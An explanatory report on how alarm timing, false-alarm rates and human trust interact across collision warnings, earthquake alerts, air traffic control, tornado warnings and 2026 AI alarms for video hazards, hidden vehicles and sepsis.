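The deadline depends on how people respond as well as on the hazard. In the 1990s James Kuchar, an aerospace engineer, developed a version of the ROC curve that includes the human response, called the System Operating Characteristic curve. It plots the probability that an alert will succeed, meaning no accident follows it, against the probability that it is unnecessary, meaning no accident would have happened without it.

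When a car approaches a stopped lorry, an alert given far from the lorry is almost certain to succeed, but it is probably unnecessary, because most drivers would brake anyway. It therefore sits in the top right corner of the graph. As the car gets closer without slowing, the alert becomes less likely to be unnecessary and the point moves left. Once the driver no longer has time to react and stop, the chance of success falls sharply and the point drops towards the bottom left corner. The best moment for the alert is when the point is closest to the top left corner.

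Kuchar (1997), in *Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles*, used these curves to study rear-end collisions. Uncertainty about how quickly the driver would respond had the greatest effect on the system's performance. The expected sensor errors made little difference, so a more precise sensor would not have improved that system much. The designer has to allow for drivers who respond slowly, and an alert early enough for them will seem unnecessary to drivers who respond quickly.

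A rule based on these curves compares alerting now only with never alerting. This is a weakness, because a system that stays silent can still alert a few seconds later, when it knows more. Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, account for this with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action affects the probabilities of what happens next. The designer assigns a value to each final outcome and works backwards to find the best action in every situation.

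In their main example, one aircraft flies level while another descends towards it. The second should level off 1,000 feet above the first, but it has a 25% chance of continuing down onto a collision course. Winder and Kuchar give a safe flight without an alert a value of 1.1, a safe flight after an alert 1, and a collision 0. If failing to level off always led to a collision, never alerting would be worth 0.75 × 1.1, or about 0.83. Alerting at once is worth nearly 1, so the curve-based rule sounds the alarm. But if the system can wait to see whether the other aircraft levels off and still alert in time, waiting is worth up to 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.25 × 1, or about 1.08.

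Winder and Kuchar then simulated 10,000 encounters in which the second aircraft levelled off. The curve-based rule gave an alert in every one, and the rule that allowed for later alerts gave none. Waiting led to seven collisions in a separate run of 10,000 alerts, where the curve-based rule had none. When they adjusted the curve-based rule so that its alerts were unnecessary as often as the other rule's, about 2% of its alerts ended in a collision, around 20 times the other rule's rate.

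The simulation probably overstates the benefit of waiting, because the aircraft starts to climb at full speed as soon as the alert sounds. TCAS allows pilots up to five seconds to respond, and Kuchar's earlier work on cars suggests that variation in response time matters a lot. The waiting rule also needs a good estimate of how often aircraft fail to level off and how they behave when they fail to. Still, its advantage at equal rates of unnecessary alerts is large, and it comes from better timing rather than better sensors.

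### A few seconds before an earthquake

Earthquake warnings have some of the tightest deadlines of any public alarm. An earthquake sends out fast, weak waves followed by slower, stronger ones. Sensors near the source detect the first waves, software estimates the earthquake's size and location, and phones can sound before the strong waves arrive. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes*, a replay of the 2023 disaster in Türkiye, uses typical speeds of 6 kilometres a second for the fast waves and 3.5 for the slow ones. At those speeds, strong shaking would reach a town 35 kilometres from the source after ten seconds, and one 20 kilometres away after less than six.

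A false alert in China on August 24, 2026, shows how much an earthquake estimate can change in two seconds. According to Global Times' *False alarm* (2026), a laboratory in Chengdu warned of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground began to move in Yibin. It lowered its estimate to 6.4 one second later and to 3.7 a second after that, before settling on 3.9. The true magnitude was 4.7.

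If the system had waited until the seventh second, it would have avoided the panic. In a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake, the same wait would have left people 35 kilometres away with three seconds of warning instead of five, and people 20 kilometres away with none. Even the later estimate was too low by 0.8.

Waiting for a better estimate of an earthquake's magnitude can't remove most of the errors in alerts of damaging shaking. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, studied alerts meant to tell people that shaking will exceed a damaging level. Shaking varies so much from place to place that correct alerts are not the most common outcome, even when the system has the right magnitude and location. Misses are more common than false alerts, which are infrequent.

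Designers can catch more of the damaging shaking by also alerting people who will probably feel only a little. California's MyShake app alerts anyone likely to experience even "weak" shaking, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026). When a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck Mendocino County on June 24, 2026, alerts reached more than a million people, CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026) reports. Barmann (2026), in *Bay Area Wakes Up to Yet Another Earthquake Alert*, writes that the first alert put the magnitude at 6.0 and that people in San Francisco felt little. For most of the people alerted, the alert was a foreseeable result of the low threshold rather than a malfunction.

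But a low threshold doesn't always provide more time. In the replay of the Türkiye earthquake, alerts very close to the epicentre arrived at almost the same moment with any of three thresholds. Near the source, the system needs most of the available time to detect the earthquake and send the alert.

Better use of an earthquake's first waves can improve both speed and accuracy. *Improving the Rapidity of Magnitude Estimation for Earthquake Early Warning Systems* describes a new formula for Japan's Shinkansen high-speed trains. The formula accounts for how ground movement grows during the first seconds, which older methods left out. It reduced missed warnings by about 21% and gave many alerts sooner when applied to past earthquakes.

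AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026) reports that Japan's national system also issued a false alert on October 16, 2026, warning of a magnitude 9.9 earthquake, which would have been the largest ever recorded. The actual earthquake was magnitude 6.9, and people in Japan barely felt it. The system had placed the source near the Kuril Islands instead of off Kamchatka, which is further from Japan. The meteorological agency took eight minutes to withdraw the warning.

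Someone who only has to get under a table loses almost nothing by acting on the first estimate. A railway or factory loses more by stopping, so if it is far enough from the source, it may do better to wait a second or two for a revised estimate. Waiting that long wouldn't necessarily have helped in October, when the official correction came minutes after any strong shaking would have arrived.

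## Whether false alarms make people ignore true ones

Designers can often make an alarm sound earlier by accepting more false alarms, but the extra time helps only if people still respond. Since Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect in 1984, researchers have looked for it in laboratories, air traffic control centres, driving simulators and records of tornado deaths, and have found it in some but not all of them.

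### Two kinds of trust

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (assuming there is no hazard when the alarm is silent). An earlier experiment, reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had shown signs of this difference.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. Suppose the false-alarm rate at the plant in the running example doubled from 5% to 10%. The predictive value would fall from 15.4% to 8.3%, but the chance of a hazard when the alarm is silent would stay at about 0.1%. The operator would have good reason to trust the alarm less when it sounds, but not when it is silent.

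Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to report a failure. One group had no alarm and a second had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 safe trials. A fourth had an alarm that never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

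| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms accepted | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Seconds to report a failure when the alarm sounded | 0.91 (no alarm) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Sensitivity in telling failures from safe trials | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

As predicted, misses did not reduce compliance. Students whose alarm missed most failures still responded at once when it sounded, and by watching the gauge they caught 95% of the failures the alarm missed.

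Students whose alarm often sounded falsely rarely ignored a true alarm, but they took about 1.3 seconds longer to respond than students with a perfect alarm. Dixon and colleagues think these students were double-checking the gauge. Even so, they wrongly accepted 35% of the false alarms and were worse at telling failures from safe trials than students with no alarm.

The extra 1.3 seconds would make no difference at a plant with 25 minutes to spare. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 38 metres in the extra time, which could easily cause a crash.

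False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet their average joystick error before any alarm was 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. The group whose alarm missed many failures averaged 182, which was not statistically significantly different from 243.

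The false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, so some students who looked at the gauge early may just have been preparing for an alarm that was almost certain to come. Dixon and colleagues doubted this explanation because students who had prepared should have responded faster. The study was also small, with only eight students in each group.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler removed some of these problems. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred pictures. A red (alarm) or green ("safe") cue appeared before every picture, so both signals were equally noticeable, and students learned after each picture whether they had been right. When red cues were right 90% of the time, students complied with them about equally whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But when green cues were right 90% of the time, students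 relied on them if red cues were right 95% of the time and not at all if red cues were right 75% of the time.

False alarms and misses were equally visible here, which counts against the popular explanation that people notice false alarms more. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something, so any fault in the system makes them less willing to relax. The evidence is mixed. When people searched aerial photographs for weapons in an experiment by Rice (2009), each kind of error reduced both compliance and reliance, though false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

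False alarms can be expensive if they make people stop trusting that no alarm means no hazard. If they made the plant's operator check the gauges on every shift without an alarm, the checks would cost about twice what they saved.

### Responding as often as alarms are true

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people broke off from a tracking task to respond to a warning. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both good tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when a warning's predictive value (the probability that it was true) was high, and most responses were slow when it was low. At values in between, responses were either fast or slow, with few near the average. The participants' strategies were close to the best possible given the bonuses and penalties.

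In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time. A person who probability matches, responding to a random 75% of alarms, is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

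It is far worse when a missed hazard costs much more than a needless response. A matching operator at the plant would act on 15.4% of alarms, which would lead to 90 shutdowns and about 86 failures:

90 × 1 + 86.2 × 50 = 4,398

That cost is only a little lower than the 5,000 for ignoring every alarm, and four times the 1,085 for obeying every alarm. With the higher threshold described earlier, at which 42% of alarms are true, the same operator would have about 69 failures and a total cost of 3,524. Matching therefore supports the case for fewer alarms, and it resembles the assumption about compliance in Roulston and Smith's simplest model. But nobody in Bliss's experiment had alarms that were true as rarely as the plant's, so 15.4% is a guess about how its operator would behave.

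A direct test of thresholds found the opposite. In two experiments with a total of 132 students, researchers varied an alarm's threshold along a single ROC curve while the students did several tasks at once. Under a light workload, students responded fastest to true alarms when the threshold was highest. But they performed best overall with a low threshold, because the faster responses did not make up for the extra events that the alarm missed. The threshold mattered more under a heavy workload. A designer who raises a threshold to win back people's trust needs to know that compliance will rise enough to offset the additional missed events.

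### Controllers who had already seen the conflict

Air traffic controllers receive many unhelpful alerts. A conflict alert warns them that two aircraft are about to come too close together, and a low-altitude alert warns that an aircraft is too low. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared radar data with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude alerts at 22 American facilities.

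Controllers did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts at the centres that handle cruising aircraft, and to 44% at those that handle aircraft near airports. For low-altitude alerts, the figures were 91% and 61%. None of the alerts without a response led to an operational error, the official term for letting aircraft get too close, so these high rates don't necessarily show a severe cry-wolf effect. In 67% of the conflicts that controllers acted on, they acted before the alert. About a third of conflict alerts were so short that the controller must already have dealt with the problem, or it had gone away by itself.

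Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance. They count an alert as a nuisance if it gives the controller no useful information, even when the software has correctly followed its rules. For example, a controller who has already told one of the aircraft to turn has no reason to respond again when the alert sounds.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for the cry-wolf effect in 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones, no more likely to leave them unanswered, and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. Controllers often acted before the alert.

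These findings show that skilled people can cope with many false alerts when they have a good view of the hazard themselves, but not that ignoring alerts is safe. Between 44% and 62% of 607 alerts is roughly 300, and even with no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. A comparison of five facilities could also miss a moderate effect. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, requested the 2007 study after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. Allendoerfer and colleagues still recommended that reducing nuisance alerts be a top priority.

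The plant's operator is less able than an air traffic controller to notice a hazard without an alarm. The controller's main job is to watch the same aircraft that the software tracks, while an operator with dozens of gauges may learn of a stuck valve only from the alarm.

### Drivers and false warnings

The order in which people get true and false alarms can matter as much as the number. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026) tested 80 drivers on a simulated motorway. Each driver got three alerts to make way for an emergency vehicle, about 18 seconds before it would pass. One of the three was false, and no vehicle came.

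Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 1.58 seconds, compared with 8.45 seconds for drivers who received a false alert before their first true one. By the last alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the delays were 3.6 and 3.95 seconds, and the order of the alerts no longer made a detectable difference.

A single false alarm therefore did a lot of harm when it was all a driver knew about the system, and a single true one undid most of it. At the plant, only about one alarm in 6.5 is true, so an operator would usually get several false alarms before a true one restored some confidence. Drivers could also look in the mirror, so some who waited may have wanted to see the vehicle first.

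Most earlier experiments with collision warnings used few false alarms and found little effect. According to Weibull and colleagues, a limited number of false alarms doesn't change what drivers do, but drivers comply less once most warnings are false. One study found that an oversensitive system could help, because drivers who had learned to ignore it were less affected when it missed a critical hazard.

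In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) examined false alarms and the timing of warnings. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched real dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds. Every clip contained a hazard, such as a car pulling out, and the driver had to say as quickly as possible whether it was on the left or the right. In most trials three beeps sounded, starting between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after.

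Beeps at any of these times made drivers respond faster, and earlier beeps helped more. Beeps half a second early saved about 0.4 seconds, or 12 metres of travel at 30 metres a second. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points but stayed above 90%. A fifth of trials had no beep, so drivers could evidently tolerate missed warnings as well as poorly timed ones.

The second experiment, with 48 new drivers, added clips without hazards and beeps that were false alarms. The beeps matched what was in the clip 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, and they no longer helped either group detect hazards. The 50% group was right to ignore them, because a hazard was equally likely with or without a beep. But the 80% group could have benefited, because a beep raised the probability of a hazard from 50% to 80%. These drivers still heard the beeps, since a false one made them answer faster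 in clips without a hazard.

False alarms may not be the only reason for the change. In the first experiment, drivers knew a hazard was coming and only had to find it, while in the second they also had to decide whether there was one. Average response time with a beep rose from about 0.3 to 1.7 seconds. Drivers also spotted most hazards without help, so a warning had little room to improve their performance. In the second experiment, Song and Wolfe used only beeps that started with the hazard, so it's unclear whether an earlier warning would have remained useful despite the false alarms.

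Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alarms people hear in a session may matter more than the rate. Their drivers heard at least 20, while drivers in the simulator studies that found little effect heard eight or fewer. People may also forgive an alarm when they can see what caused it. A driver warned about a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb may think the warning unnecessary but reasonable, whereas the same warning on an empty road is plainly false. Earlier studies that Song and Wolfe describe found that unnecessary alarms reduced compliance less than false ones.

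This could also help explain the controllers' behaviour, since a conflict alert usually concerns two aircraft that really are near each other. People may lose trust faster in an AI alarm that gives no reason than in one that shows the reading or object that triggered it, even if both are wrong equally often.

### Tornado warnings and deaths

Laboratory experiments can't show whether false alarms lead to deaths. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter tested whether American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in parts of the country where a larger share of warnings were false, after allowing for other differences.

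False alarms did make people ignore true warnings, according to "False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties" (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), a study of US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher. The national share fell over the period, which cut deaths by an estimated 4–11%.

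Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead time, the time between the warning and the tornado, had effects on casualties of about the same size. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to avoid false alarms. If so, its threshold for issuing a warning was already about right, but forecasters later raised it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that their skill had not changed, so fewer false alarms meant more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover.

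*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, casts doubt on how the effect works. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual share of false warnings in their county, which also did not predict whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter.

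People may misremember what they did in past storms, so deaths are the better measure. But the deaths could have another cause. Tornadoes might be both harder to forecast and more dangerous in some areas, such as those where they often strike at night, and a statistical model can adjust only for the differences it includes. If people don't know how often their local warnings are false, the false alarm rate seems less likely to be what keeps them from taking shelter, though they could still have a general sense that nothing usually happens. The cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is plausible, but its size is much less certain than the percentages suggest.

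More warning time isn't always better either. Black and Ashley (2011) summarise earlier work by Simmons and Sutter, in which casualties fell as lead time rose to about 15 minutes. Beyond that, deaths were higher than with no warning, possibly because people who wait a while without seeing a tornado decide the warning was false. In a later book, quoted by TraderPlanet, Simmons and Sutter claim only that lead times beyond 15 minutes don't reduce casualties further.

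This would matter for any alarm that predicts far ahead. The plant's operator is right to worry less as quiet minutes pass, but only because the hazard could already have struck. If a tornado is forecast to arrive in 30 minutes, a quiet first 15 minutes is no evidence against the warning. People may be less likely to mistake the quiet for a false alarm if the warning includes the expected arrival time.

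### What people do when they are short of time

An operator who has no time to check an alarm can only obey or ignore it. By the cost–loss rule, time pressure should make the plant's operator obey more often, because obeying has the lower expected loss. If the loss from a failure were only 5, ignoring would have the lower expected loss, so the operator should ignore more alarms under time pressure.

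People under pressure change their behaviour, but not always in the way that the consequences of a mistake would justify. McBride, Rogers and Fisk found in 2011 that a heavier workload made people comply more with automation but did not affect their reliance on it. Weibull and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people responded less well to alarms as their main task got harder and as the alarm task became more demanding. Most based how often they responded on the alarm's reliability. A few responded to every alarm and one responded to none, explaining that an all-or-none rule left the most attention for the main task.

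Manzey and colleagues' experiments on checking may reconcile these results. Giving people an extra task pushed them towards whichever response was more likely to be correct, which meant obeying alarms that were usually true and ignoring those that rarely were.

That made sense in the experiment, where both kinds of error cost the same. At the plant, where a failure costs as much as 50 shutdowns, a busy operator who did the same would probably ignore most alarms and lose far more than if they had obeyed them. Haste is most dangerous when alarms are usually false and failures are very costly.

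A heavy workload and a deadline both leave less room for checking, although a busy person can make time by putting the other task aside and someone facing a deadline can't. A plant can prepare for both by deciding in advance which alarms operators must obey without checking. This won't guarantee that they obey, as the low share of pilots who correctly follow TCAS shows, but they won't have to work out the cost–loss ratio in an emergency.

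### Noticing that an alarm has got worse

All of this assumes people know roughly how good the alarm is. An AI alarm can get worse when a sensor ages or the plant changes, and its operators then need to trust it less.

People aren't very good at judging an aid even when its quality is constant. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort products by length with the help of an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. The 90% aid was more accurate than the students, and the 70% aid was meant to be less accurate. Students used the better aid too little, although they made better use of it when told after each decision whether they had been right. They also used the worse aid, even with this feedback.

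Wiczorek and Meyer call this misuse, but giving the weaker aid some weight can be sensible. They aimed for students with a sensitivity of about 1.7, and the weaker aid's was 1.05. If a student and the aid judged independently, the formula for combining their judgments gives a sensitivity of about 2.0, higher than either alone. It would still be a mistake to follow the weaker aid as if it were the better one.

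Changing an aid's threshold can also alter people's own judgement. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images with an aid whose threshold changed partway through. The aid marked a mine in 12% of empty images and missed 22% of mines at one setting, compared with 24% and 10% at the second. People who had not been told about the change reported mines more readily when the aid used the second setting. Those who had been told stayed about as cautious as before and trusted the aid more overall.

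Neither group's trust differed between the two settings. That may have been reasonable, since the aid made 17 errors per 100 images in both. But if missing a mine is much worse than a false alarm, the setting that misses fewer mines is much better, and a person who judges an aid by its total errors won't notice the difference.

An increase in misses is especially hard to notice when hazards are rare. Suppose the miss rate of the plant's alarm rose from 10% to 30%. A test of the alarm that could raise a false alert only once in about 10,000 shifts would need roughly 30 hazards to detect the change, according to Lorden's formula for the shortest possible detection delay. That would take about 3,000 shifts, or nearly three years at three shifts a day. By then the alarm would have missed about nine hazards instead of three.

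If the false-alarm rate doubled from 5% to 10% instead, the same kind of test would take about 450 shifts, or five months. Operators would also hear nearly twice as many alarms, so they are likely to notice that an alarm has become more annoying long before they could notice that it has become less safe. If engineers respond to complaints by raising the threshold, misses will rise further, and operators will have even less chance of noticing.

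Engineers at a plant could check whether an alarm still detects hazards, without waiting for real ones, by regularly playing recordings of past or simulated hazards to it and counting how many it catches. Thirty such tests might take an afternoon, but they would only show whether the alarm had become worse at detecting the kinds of hazard the engineers had thought to include.

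## How accurate and how early today's AI alarms are

In 2026 researchers published error rates and warning times for AI systems that watch video, listen for hidden traffic and monitor hospital patients. The warning times ranged from less than two seconds to several hours.

### Spotting danger on video

Multimodal language models, the kind used in chatbots that accept pictures, could in principle watch any camera for any sort of danger. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 13 of them on 740 short videos in *PaSBench-Video*. In 481 videos, an accident follows a visible sign of danger, such as an infant starting to climb the rail of a cot. The other 259 show ordinary scenes, in which the model should give no warning.

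For each dangerous video, the researchers marked the first frame that justified a warning and the frame in which the accident began. Each model saw a three-second window of video that moved forward 0.3 seconds at a time, along with its own notes on the earlier footage. A warning was well timed only if it came after the first visible sign and at least one second before the accident. The strictest measure required a model's first warning to be well timed and to name the right cause.

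No model did this in more than 20.0% of the dangerous videos. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave some warning at least a second before the accident in 93.6% of them, but it often started warning before a hazard appeared. Its first warning was well timed in 30.8% of the dangerous videos, and about a third of those well-timed warnings named the wrong cause. It also gave a warning in about 83% of the safe videos.

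Models with higher scores on the strictest measure tended to give more false alarms. The correlation was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models differ mainly in how readily they sound the alarm.

That claim is too strong. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and there are clear exceptions. For example, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 14.3%, but Gemini 3 Flash gave warnings in 27% of the safe videos and Claude Opus 4.7 in 46.7%.

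Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on videos of daily life than on videos of driving. With home and security cameras, its first warning was well timed in 56.2% of dangerous videos, and it gave false alarms in 22.7% of safe ones. With dashcams, the figures were 6.2% and 81.9%. These percentages cover only the collections with both dangerous and safe videos. Across all the dangerous videos, its first warning was well timed in 41.3% of those from daily life and 12.4% of those from driving.

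Zhao and colleagues suggest that danger at home usually looks different from normal activity, while ordinary traffic looks much like the moments before a crash. The time available for a warning probably matters too. In the home-camera videos, the accident typically came 12 seconds after the first visible sign, compared with 2.5 seconds in the dashcam videos. Even a random warning is more likely to fall within the longer period. The longer period can't explain the false alarms, though, because those come from separate videos in which nothing goes wrong.

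Claude Opus 4.7 warned at least a second before the accident in 84.6% of the dangerous driving videos, but it warned almost as often in the safe ones, so its warnings were almost no evidence of danger. In the videos of daily life, a warning was about 3.7 times as likely in a dangerous video as in a safe one, compared with 18 times for the plant's alarm.

Some features of the test may have affected the scores. When the first sign of danger was ambiguous, the researchers marked the later frame, so a sensible early warning could count as premature. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped select the dangerous videos, which may have favoured it. The 79 videos of factories and patient care were AI-generated, and the test included no safe videos of either setting, so it can't measure how often these models would give false alarms in a factory.

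### Warnings slower than the accident

When the first warning came after the first visible sign of an accident but before the accident itself, the median time left to act was 1.7 seconds. More than a third of these warnings left less than one second.

Even these figures overstate how well the models would perform on a live camera, because the test did not count their response time. The fastest, GPT-5.4 mini, took a median of 3.5 seconds to process each piece of video. With that delay, a warning that would otherwise come 1.7 seconds before an accident would arrive 1.8 seconds after it. In the typical driving video, only 2.2 seconds passed between the first visible sign of danger and the accident, so even a model that recognised every danger at the first sign would usually have responded too late. A home camera with 12 seconds to spare would still give more than eight seconds' warning.

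Two small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware took more than 100 seconds. Cost is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues estimate that watching one camera with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost up to $12,000 a day with one request every three seconds, a tenth as often as in the test.

These results are for models available in May 2026, and AI companies have since released stronger ones. For driving, a newer model would have to be much faster and much better at telling danger from ordinary traffic. The automatic brakes described earlier avoid much of the delay because they run on dedicated equipment in the car.

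### How a 1% error rate becomes an alarm a minute

Microphones can pick up the engine and tyre noise of a vehicle that a building hides from cameras. Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Evidence of Absence*, developed software that uses this noise to warn a driver. They tested it on recordings from a 56-microphone array on a stationary car at blind junctions. A hidden vehicle approached in 42 of the recordings, and the other 41 contained no hazard.

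The designer chooses a limit on the share of safe time windows in which the alarm may sound. Limits of 1%, 2% and 5% led to 58, 107 and 262 false alarms an hour. Even the 1% limit allows frequent false alarms because the software makes a new decision every tenth of a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% of those is 360. One alarm usually lasts for several windows, so the driver would hear fewer separate alarms, about one a minute.

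At the 2% limit, the software detected 88% of the hidden vehicles, an average of 1.7 seconds before they came into view. At 5%, it detected 93%, with 2.2 seconds of warning. An older method detected all of them 2.3 seconds ahead, but gave 350 false alarms an hour. Fewer false alarms meant a later warning, as the theory of detection delay predicts.

The hourly figures are rough because the recordings without a hazard total only about six minutes. The figure of 107 false alarms an hour is based on 11 alarms, and its 95% range is 19 to 214.

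An hourly rate also makes this alarm look worse than it might be in use, because stops at a blind junction are much shorter than an hour. The 41 recordings without a hazard last about nine seconds each. If each counts as one stop, 11 false alarms is roughly one for every four stops. About a quarter of the alarms would be true if a hidden vehicle were coming at one stop in ten, and about three-quarters if one were coming at half of the stops.

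A stationary driver can also respond just by waiting another couple of seconds. Because the delay is so short, the driver should obey the alarm even if it is usually false.

The software worked much less well in a moving car, detecting only 29% of hidden vehicles at the 2% limit, because the car's own noise interfered with the microphones. It also worked less well in unfamiliar places. When Xu and Sankar retrained its vehicle-sound recogniser without recordings from the test junction, detection fell to 76% and false alarms rose to 282 an hour.

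The same arithmetic applies to a camera that watches a home all day. The safe home and security videos in the other test lasted 48 seconds on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 gave a false alarm in 22.7% of them. A day contains 1,800 stretches of that length, so at the same rate, counting at most one alarm in each, one camera would give about 400 false alarms a day. The real number would probably be lower, because an empty room has less in it to trigger an alarm than the test videos did.

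### Sepsis alarms

Hospitals use AI alarms for sepsis, a much slower hazard. In this life-threatening condition, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality.

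The best-known sepsis alarm comes from Epic, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025), the alarm caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that it also went off in about 18% of stays without sepsis.

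Epic had reported much better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests of the first version of Epic's tool.

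Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the alarm caught 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
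|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Threshold (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The second version was more accurate than the first at every site. MetroHealth's false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, but its alarms were less likely to be true because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The thresholds differed widely, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or get far more false alarms.

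The alarm catches fewer cases than the 60% suggests. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the software can't score them reliably. These patients made up 10–30% of sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the alarm caught 42–54% of all cases.

The table counts each hospital visit once, by its first alarm. But the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and a patient's score can stay above the threshold for hours. If every high score set off an alert, staff would have to handle 21–35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce their number but not make them more accurate.

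The alarm may also have influenced its own results. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Some false alarms may therefore have counted as true. The overall rate of sepsis did not rise when the hospitals switched to the new version, which suggests any effect was small.

### Whether sepsis alarms save lives

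An early alarm helps only if treatment starts sooner. In the 2026 test, the median warning came 1.4–7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics. That leaves time for earlier treatment, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether fewer patients died.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alarms in emergency care and found that only three measured the effect on real patients.

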